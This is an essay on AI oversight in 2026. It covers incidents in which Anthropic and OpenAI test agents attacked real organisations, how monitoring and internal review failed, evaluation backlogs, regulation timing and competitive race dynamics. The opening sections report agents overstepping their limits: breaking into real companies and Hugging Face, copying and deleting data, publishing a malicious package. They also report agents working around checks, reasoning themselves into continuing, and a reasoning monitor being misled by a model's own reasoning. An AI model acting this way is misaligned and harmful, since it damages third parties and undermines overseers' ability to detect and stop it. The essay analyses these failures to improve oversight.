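| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | No, although it recognised that the company was real |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used it to get into a security company's systems | No; the public library's own security system removed the package after about an hour |
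| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the company was real |

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything was part of the exercise. But in September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

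The main reason was a set of experiments with Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript and strengthened the evidence that its targets were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the task history were much more likely to conclude that the targets were real. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

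This is a problem for a common form of oversight, in which one AI system reads another's written reasoning for signs of trouble. When Anthropic ran its new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate set of monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

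### Which of the four powers failed

In every case at Anthropic, monitoring failed first. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and nobody watched closely enough to notice that the internet was real, so nobody could challenge the tests or stop them. The research model's decision to stop offers little reassurance, since it continued the attack in most reruns. The January test also lacked the simplest kind of stop, a working way for the model to give up.

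Anthropic did better at taking responsibility afterwards. It told the affected organisations within days of finding the first three incidents, published an account of its mistakes and corrected its explanation. It has also signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks and access to staff and confidential records. But Anthropic took more than six months to discover the January incident, and could not tell the affected organisations until then.

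OpenAI's failure to notice the problem was less complete, which makes it more troubling. Staff knew several of the relevant facts by the end of June, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board in early July. Going by the published account, internal challenge failed too. The on-call staff advised against stopping, and OpenAI mentions nobody whose job was to argue for stopping.

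OpenAI was able to intervene once staff decided to, taking the service offline on 5 July and shutting the tests down on 19 July. It had no rule about when to intervene, and has since promised to clarify who decides in such cases. Under its new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Much will depend on what counts as a false alarm, because on 27 June staff correctly identified the activity and still let it continue.

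OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the team had an alert two weeks before the break-in and the tests continued.

OpenAI has explained a lot about the incidents, and it admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But it does not identify who let the June test continue or who approved the restart, so nobody outside the company can ask those people for their reasons.

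### Misalignment, poor security or weak oversight

The case for calling this misalignment is strong, and OpenAI itself uses the word "misaligned". METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

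There is less evidence that the agents had goals of their own. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass their tests, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to conceal evidence. The UN panel nevertheless warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

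Others would call the incidents an ordinary security failure. The panel's own default interpretation is that basic security was neglected. This fits Anthropic's incidents well, because the tests were not properly sealed off and the models used simple methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. The damage was also modest. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and its agents took four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data from Hugging Face.

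It fits OpenAI's incident less well. Those agents found previously unknown flaws, and when staff closed one route, the agents found another almost at once. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. The harm stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to get help with a test. Luck may also have helped, since many of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July and METR could not find out why.

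The third reading, great capability combined with weak oversight, best explains how long the trouble lasted. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) complain in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle and neglects an established remedy, corporate liability. They are right that people decided to continue in June and to restart in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and argue that organisations give control away to AI one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it. That is only partly true here, because OpenAI chose to let thousands of agents run for days but never gave them administrator rights.

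The claim that no malice was needed holds for the developers and the people running the tests. It is less helpful about the agents, which as far as anyone can tell bore nobody ill will but worked hard to get around checks. An overseer who expected only honest mistakes would have been unprepared for them. Better oversight would probably have shortened the incident and might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have changed what training had taught the agents to do.

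### Five incidents at two companies

These cases show that a leading AI company may not promptly notice when its agents attack somebody. They don't show how often that happens. Anthropic's first search found six offending runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed the January case and covered only cybersecurity tests. All five incidents happened in tests in which models were told to break into systems, with the usual safeguards off. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from its coding product made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That is reassuring about the product, but much of a company's research runs without those protections.

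The cases also do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are worse than their competitors. Both companies searched their records and published what they found, and a company that never searches will have nothing to disclose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly went against what their developers or users intended.

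It is hard to tell from these incidents what a stronger overseer would have done, because no company in the sample had an outside supervisor with the power to halt a test. Such a supervisor might have insisted on understanding the message board before allowing the July restart. But it might also have interpreted the June alert as OpenAI's own staff did, as a security test behaving oddly, and let the test run.

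## Why checking falls behind building

An overseer can prevent harm only by noticing a problem, deciding what to do and stopping the system before the harm happens. In symbols,

T_notice + T_decide + T_stop < T_harm.

An engineer watching an agent may have seconds or hours to check its actions. An evaluator has weeks before the company replaces the model under review with its next one. Legislators take years to pass a law, and companies may have moved on to a different kind of AI by the time it takes effect.

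Under OpenAI's current arrangements for agents, staff have 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false, and they can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to spread through its systems, so an alert in the first few hours would have left plenty of time to interrupt them. Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package was a harder case because it was available for only about an hour. A 30-minute review would have taken up half that time, and halting the model would not have withdrawn the package.

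An agent can do some things, such as delete a file, faster than a person can read an alert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. When an agent can do harm before anyone could notice, people have to decide beforehand what it may access.

### A backlog of models

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 8 weeks and one outside team needs 12 weeks to review each (these numbers are invented). In a year, the company finishes 6.5 models and the team reviews about 4.3, so about two go unreviewed. If the company finishes one every 4 weeks instead, about nine go unreviewed.

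| New model every | Models a year | Reviews a year by one team | Unreviewed after a year | Teams needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4.3 | 4.3 | None | 1 |
| 8 weeks | 6.5 | 4.3 | About 2 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 13 | 4.3 | About 9 | 3 |

With a single team, the wait for a verdict also grows. At one model every 8 weeks, the first gets its verdict after 12 weeks. The second waits 4 weeks for the team to be free, so its verdict takes 16 weeks, and the sixth model's verdict takes 32 weeks.

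More teams would clear the queue, but each review would still take 12 weeks, so the verdict on every model would arrive after its successor. If the company produced a model every 4 weeks, the verdict would arrive just as the third successor appeared. To shorten the delay, evaluators would have to start before the model is finished or split each review among people working at the same time. Otherwise the company would have to wait for each review to finish, which would cut its output from 6.5 models a year to 4.3.

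METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The roughly 1,000 test runs behind one measurement should take about a day, but breakdowns, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch this to at least one or two weeks. METR also has a backlog. After a May 2026 update, its time horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement. METR warned on the same page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

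Judging a company's safety case takes longer. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 about four weeks after the date of the version it examined. For another Anthropic report from February, METR (2026) published its review on 8 May, at least ten weeks later. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. These intervals may include time spent agreeing on what METR could publish.

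METR also gave one verdict too late to serve as a warning. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but was published 16 weeks later, on 5 November. In between, Anthropic published the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

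### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

Release dates are a poor guide to the pace of development, because companies release several models built on the same base and keep stronger ones for internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the Opus 5.5 document to about six weeks before 9 November and mentions another for a smaller Haiku model, which suggests that Anthropic's new models arrived weeks or a few months apart. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum commenter gw (2026) guesses that OpenAI's two latest large pre-training efforts were five to six months apart. The interval between new models therefore depends heavily on what counts as one.

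METR tried to measure progress itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

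That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI raised the same concern about an earlier acceleration, which began with the reasoning models of 2024. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot assess it.

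In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's doubled about a year later, perhaps from the same one-time boost. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump could explain the public models alone, but argues that it doesn't fit Anthropic's internal models. Under either explanation, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If it keeps the same release schedule, each model will differ about twice as much from the last, and reviewers will have more to examine.

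If AI is the cause of a doubling in progress, researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the reasoning. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capabilities grow through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress and computing power grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

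Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times the labour in Cotra's simple model. Cotra's range is four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find. The model is rough and rests on an uncertain estimate, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Outside reviewers who can't use the same internal models would not get the same help.

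A second measurement uses pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a measure that developers could share. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

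The steeper line covers less than a year. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and the delayed improvements then arrived together. gw considers this the leading explanation, not an established fact, and it fits a sudden drop in loss well. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly once those delayed improvements run out.

A sevenfold speedup on loss also does not imply a sevenfold speedup in general. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have roughly equal loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Other capability indices show no matching break in trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in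 how well they use longer outputs.

### Publishing both times

Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new generation of AI takes to build and to check. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a predefined review of what the system can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained. The company would also state beforehand what reviewers must finish before it takes its next major step. Breaking that rule would be the reason to pause, rather than reaching a particular ratio between the two times.

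Neither number measures safety. A review's length doesn't determine its quality, and checking doesn't have to take less time than training. Rosenbacke and colleagues worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last. They would record delays such as the two months between the first signs of trouble at OpenAI in May 2026 and the company's understanding of them in July.

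A backlog can grow even when each model takes less time to check than to build, because a company can train several models at once. Suppose each model takes 16 weeks to build and 12 to check. If a model is ready every 8 weeks, a single team checking one at a time falls about two models behind in a year. To reveal the backlog, a company would need to publish the interval between models as well as the build and check times.

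Companies could manipulate both the building time and the checking time. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that building time may be undercounted because the clock starts late and stops early. But a company that wanted a favorable comparison would overcount it, by counting months of preparation as building. Checking time is easier to shrink, because a company could narrow the review or declare it complete even though the reviewers don't understand the system. Companies would time themselves until an independent supervisor exists. The proposed safeguards include having such a supervisor record both times, store the raw timestamps and publish any change to the counting rules.

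### How long two laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and those rules began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. California moved much faster with SB 53, its law on transparency in frontier AI.

| Law | Proposed | Became law | Enforceable against frontier developers | Total time |
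|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Just under a year |

A company that finishes a new model every 8 weeks would finish about 34 in the time the European law took and six in the time California's took. This comparison makes California look a little faster than it was, because its legislature had already passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the governor vetoed it. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took almost two years. SB 53 also covers far less than the AI Act, which regulates many uses of AI besides frontier models.

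In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, grants that there are often good reasons to legislate slowly, since governments have grave powers and should not use them hastily. But he worries that even the policies now gaining support are at least a year behind the technology.

### Acting too early or too late

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so its course is hard to change.

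Amodei explains why Anthropic first supported laws that required disclosure and little else. In 2023 and 2024, the company feared that AI might help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it was unclear what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

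*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which early action may entrench ineffective policies and delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. This is a sensible response to ignorance, but it takes time. If turning the evidence into a second law takes one to five years, as the first laws did, rules based on the models of 2026 will apply to new models in 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps not until 2031. Waiting also spared the companies, including Amodei's, from stricter rules.

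Whether to regulate before the evidence is complete depends partly on which mistakes people can undo. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad rule, even if firms that have adapted to it resist. There is a good case for acting on incomplete evidence to prevent irreversible harms, with rules that lapse unless lawmakers renew them. The case is weaker where mistakes are small and visible, because regulators can wait for the first ones and learn from them.

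### Whether checking can catch up

AI could speed up the checkers too. Suppose a 12-week review consists of 8 weeks of running tests and reading records, then 4 weeks of deciding what the results mean. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the review takes 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 weeks. Checkers could then keep up with a new model every 8 weeks, but not every 4. After that, only faster judgement would shorten the review much.

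AI still helps least with judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November results, which also showed that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one METR test, models had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities may improve quickly, but reviewers would then rely on AI for the decisions in which its mistakes are hardest to spot.

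Another answer is to review less. Evaluators could examine each major new model in full and then check only the changes in later versions, as long as they know which changes matter. Under a rule that required a full review only when pretraining loss fell, o3 would have received only a light check, because its loss was about the same as GPT-4o's.

People can also agree in advance on when to stop. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes, and nobody has to decide during the panic whether to halt. Such a rule reduces T_decide almost to zero. It works well when an agent tries to use a forbidden network connection, because software can detect the attempt and block it.

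A threshold is harder to apply to a whole AI model than to a share index, which everyone can see. METR needed 16 weeks to conclude that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own thresholds. Anthropic has another threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In early November, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it, while Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

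Pachocki's proposal would use loss as part of such a trigger. Each company would agree not to go beyond a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is easier to measure than danger, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss could also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or to spend the pause finding better ways to train. A training pause of several months also costs much more than a 15-minute trading halt, so a company has more reason to dispute the trigger.

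Finally, progress may slow on its own. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) reports that some experts expect automated research to accelerate progress rapidly, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Bottlenecks would support the second view. In July, METR (2026) considered possible explanations for an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. One was that AI had made coding at least 23 times faster and researchers had moved on to other work, which was now the bottleneck. In that case, speeding up coding further would add little. In a later assessment, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

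Reviewers would benefit only if the pace of development fell. In nostalgebraist's account, each company sped up once and then stayed at the new pace, which would rule out runaway acceleration but leave reviewers as far behind as before.

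## How competition makes companies move faster than they say is wise

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies said they wanted AI development to slow down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be", and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). None of them promised to slow down if the others didn't. In June, Anthropic had said it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

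These people may have been sincerely worried, since a company can be afraid of what it is building and still see little point in slowing down alone.

### Two companies deciding whether to release

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, have each finished a new model. Each can release it now or hold it back for further review. The payoffs below are invented and represent commercial value.

| | B holds back | B releases |
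|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

If company B waits, company A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Either way, A gets 1 more by releasing. The same is true of B, so both release and get 2 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the AI companies.

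Now suppose that a release adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each company would lose D. A's expected loss from its own release is 0.05 × D, and A holds back alone only if this loss is more than the 1 it would gain, which means D must exceed 20. If B is releasing a similar model anyway, B may already have created most of the risk. A's release might then add only one percentage point to the chance of disaster, in which case A holds back only if D exceeds 100.

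| Cost of a disaster (D) | A's better choice if B holds back | A's better choice if B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Release | Release |
| Between 20 and 100 | Hold back | Release |
| Above 100 | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, D is 50, so each company would lose 50 times as much in a disaster as it gains by releasing. If both hold back, they get 3 each. If both release, the total risk is 6%, and each expects 2 − 0.06 × 50 = −1. Both would much rather hold back together, and neither would release if it were sure the other would hold back. But a company that expects its rival to release does slightly better by releasing too (−1 instead of −1.5). Anthropic's June statement makes sense for a company in this position. In the original prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a company that promised to wait if its rival waited would have a reason to break the promise.

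Greater fear of a disaster doesn't always slow a company down either. A company may believe that its model is safer than a rival's and would draw away that rival's customers. It then sees releasing the model as a way to reduce the risk, so the worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to release. Each frontier company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, but if they all believe this, at least some of them must be wrong.

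Competition may be why AI companies keep racing even when some of their own staff are alarmed. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who still worked there, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

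D includes only what the company's leaders count as a loss. If they ignore harm to people outside the company, they can calculate their own risk correctly and still make a choice that is very bad for everyone else.

### A race with many teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race between any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Their model, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016, has these variables:

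- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- s is how much care a team takes, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

In one model of a race to build AI, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. When teams differ widely in capability, the most capable one usually wins whatever the others do. When they differ very little, the team that takes the most risk tends to win, and every team abandons precautions.

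Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally careful rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and cutting precautions makes its AI more dangerous if it does, so it loses ε/n on average. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

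With µ = 2, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less hostility always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

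Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose everyone can see that the leading team is ahead by a margin Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less careful than the leader by at least Δ. That is worth doing only if e × s is greater than Δ, where e is the level of enmity and s is the leader's level of care. The leader can therefore be no more careful than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses s = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. When both µ and enmity are low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

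Parts of this model resemble the market of 2026. There are few serious competitors, and anyone can compare their released systems on public benchmarks. Jakub Pachocki's proposal that companies share their pretraining loss would reveal more about who is ahead, which generally increases the danger in the model. But sharing it could also help companies check that a rival had slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, and their formulas describe teams that have no agreement.

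Other assumptions, such as a single race with one winner, fit AI companies badly. The companies release model after model, several companies earn money at once, and one that falls behind in spring can recover by autumn. Because they can respond to one another's behaviour, they also have more opportunity to cooperate than if each made a single choice. The assumption of one winner would become more realistic if recursive self-improvement gave one company a lead that no other could close.

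The model also assumes that only the winner is dangerous. But a company in third place can lose control of its agents too, so extra competitors may add more risk than the formulas predict. On the other hand, precautions in the model only slow a team down, whereas real customers may pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes.

### What happened inside the companies

The best evidence that competition weakened a company's oversight would be a record of somebody shortening a test or overruling a safety team because of a rival. Inside accounts are the next best evidence. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers include senior executives. Some of them therefore presumably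 know how these decisions are made. Nolan also reports that some former Anthropic workers say competition with OpenAI has strained Anthropic's safety mission.

In the essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic argued that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. This is good evidence that rivals' conduct affects whether Anthropic would pause, but weaker evidence that Anthropic has no choice, because it is convenient for any company to believe that its competitors would go ahead anyway.

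*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company policies, public statements and press reports to look for signs that ethics and safety staff could influence decisions. All four companies had principles and review bodies, but Frimpong concluded that these bodies were often only advisory and lost influence as pressure to deploy grew. The cases include Google's dismissal of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI, and Meta's habit of responding to problems after deployment.

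The study establishes much less about cause. Frimpong deliberately chose companies that had both strong competition and known controversies, so the study has no comparison company without competitive pressure. The sources Frimpong cites on the Google dismissals date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT set off the present commercial race. At Microsoft, Frimpong found less visible conflict but still treated the company as exposed to the same pressures. Frimpong acknowledges that one person did all the coding from public documents. The study also does not measure how long companies tested their models. Safety staff may have lost influence because of competition, but a change of management or an ordinary quarrel could look the same from outside.

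Competition doesn't always keep companies from stopping. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. A company can evidently pause on its own for a while after something has gone badly and publicly wrong, but slowing down for a year or two as a precaution is a much bigger sacrifice.

### The race to the top

A race to the bottom is competition in which each company lowers its standards because the others have. Amodei thinks this race is real, but he also thinks companies can compete to be careful, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that after a few have done this, other companies almost always become much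 more interested in that practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

In the two-company example, if a company that holds back gains more than 1 in recruits, customers and reputation, holding back becomes the better choice whatever its rival does, even if nobody fears a disaster.

Two other chief executives trust ordinary incentives more. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says companies already face "significant liability" for harm and that each should train its models at whatever pace is safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, says market forces are enough and no new laws are needed. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that badly controlled AI is bad business partly supports them.

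But buyers can reward a company only for precautions they can see, and they rarely see training runs. Liability also has limits, because a company cannot pay damages greater than the value of everything it owns.

After Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI made the same commitment. This could be a sign of a race to the top, but the Hugging Face incident had given both companies another reason to do it, so OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic. Amodei's account of recruitment is more direct evidence of imitation, although he heads a company that benefits from being known as responsible.

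Amodei also admits to a tension in the strategy, since leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. A rival can copy Anthropic's safety practices and still try to release a better model sooner. Such competition could therefore make each new model safer without reducing the number released, and by September Amodei had decided that investing in safety was no longer enough.

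### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Signatories of the July employee statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities rise so that safety work can keep up. Notebookcheck reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and that the signatories were not asking for an immediate halt. The aim was to prepare a slowdown that countries could verify, in case AI began to automate AI research.

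OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so it was less of a revolt than it might appear. Some signatories used stronger language when speaking for themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted by Axios, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to survive it.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

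In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Current models offer plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than a general appeal for caution because he specifies what the extra time is for. It also implies that a slowdown without additional safety work would achieve little.

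The plan has three steps: companies give outside evaluators access, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic committed only to the first, which lets outsiders check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down but does not itself slow development.

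Altman replied that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, but that pacing would be worth them. Demis Hassabis, the chairman and co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". He had earlier proposed an industry-funded standards body to test frontier models. Musk had suggested that competitors review each new model for a week or two before release, because they understand the technology and have an incentive to expose one another's mistakes. But competitors also have an incentive to delay a better product, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports suggest that two weeks is short for a thorough check.

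### The antitrust obstacle

If neither company will hold back alone, they could agree to hold back together, but that may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. For most agreements between competitors, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

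An agreement among AI companies to slow down might violate antitrust law even if its purpose were safety. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Courts might treat AI differently because its potential harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders, but a company would have to go through years of litigation to find out.

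The design of a pause affects the legal risk. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself, and the most if they sign a formal agreement. The risk is somewhere in between if each company separately hires the same auditor, who triggers pauses after failed tests. The terms that would make a pause dependable, such as notification, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence of an unlawful agreement.

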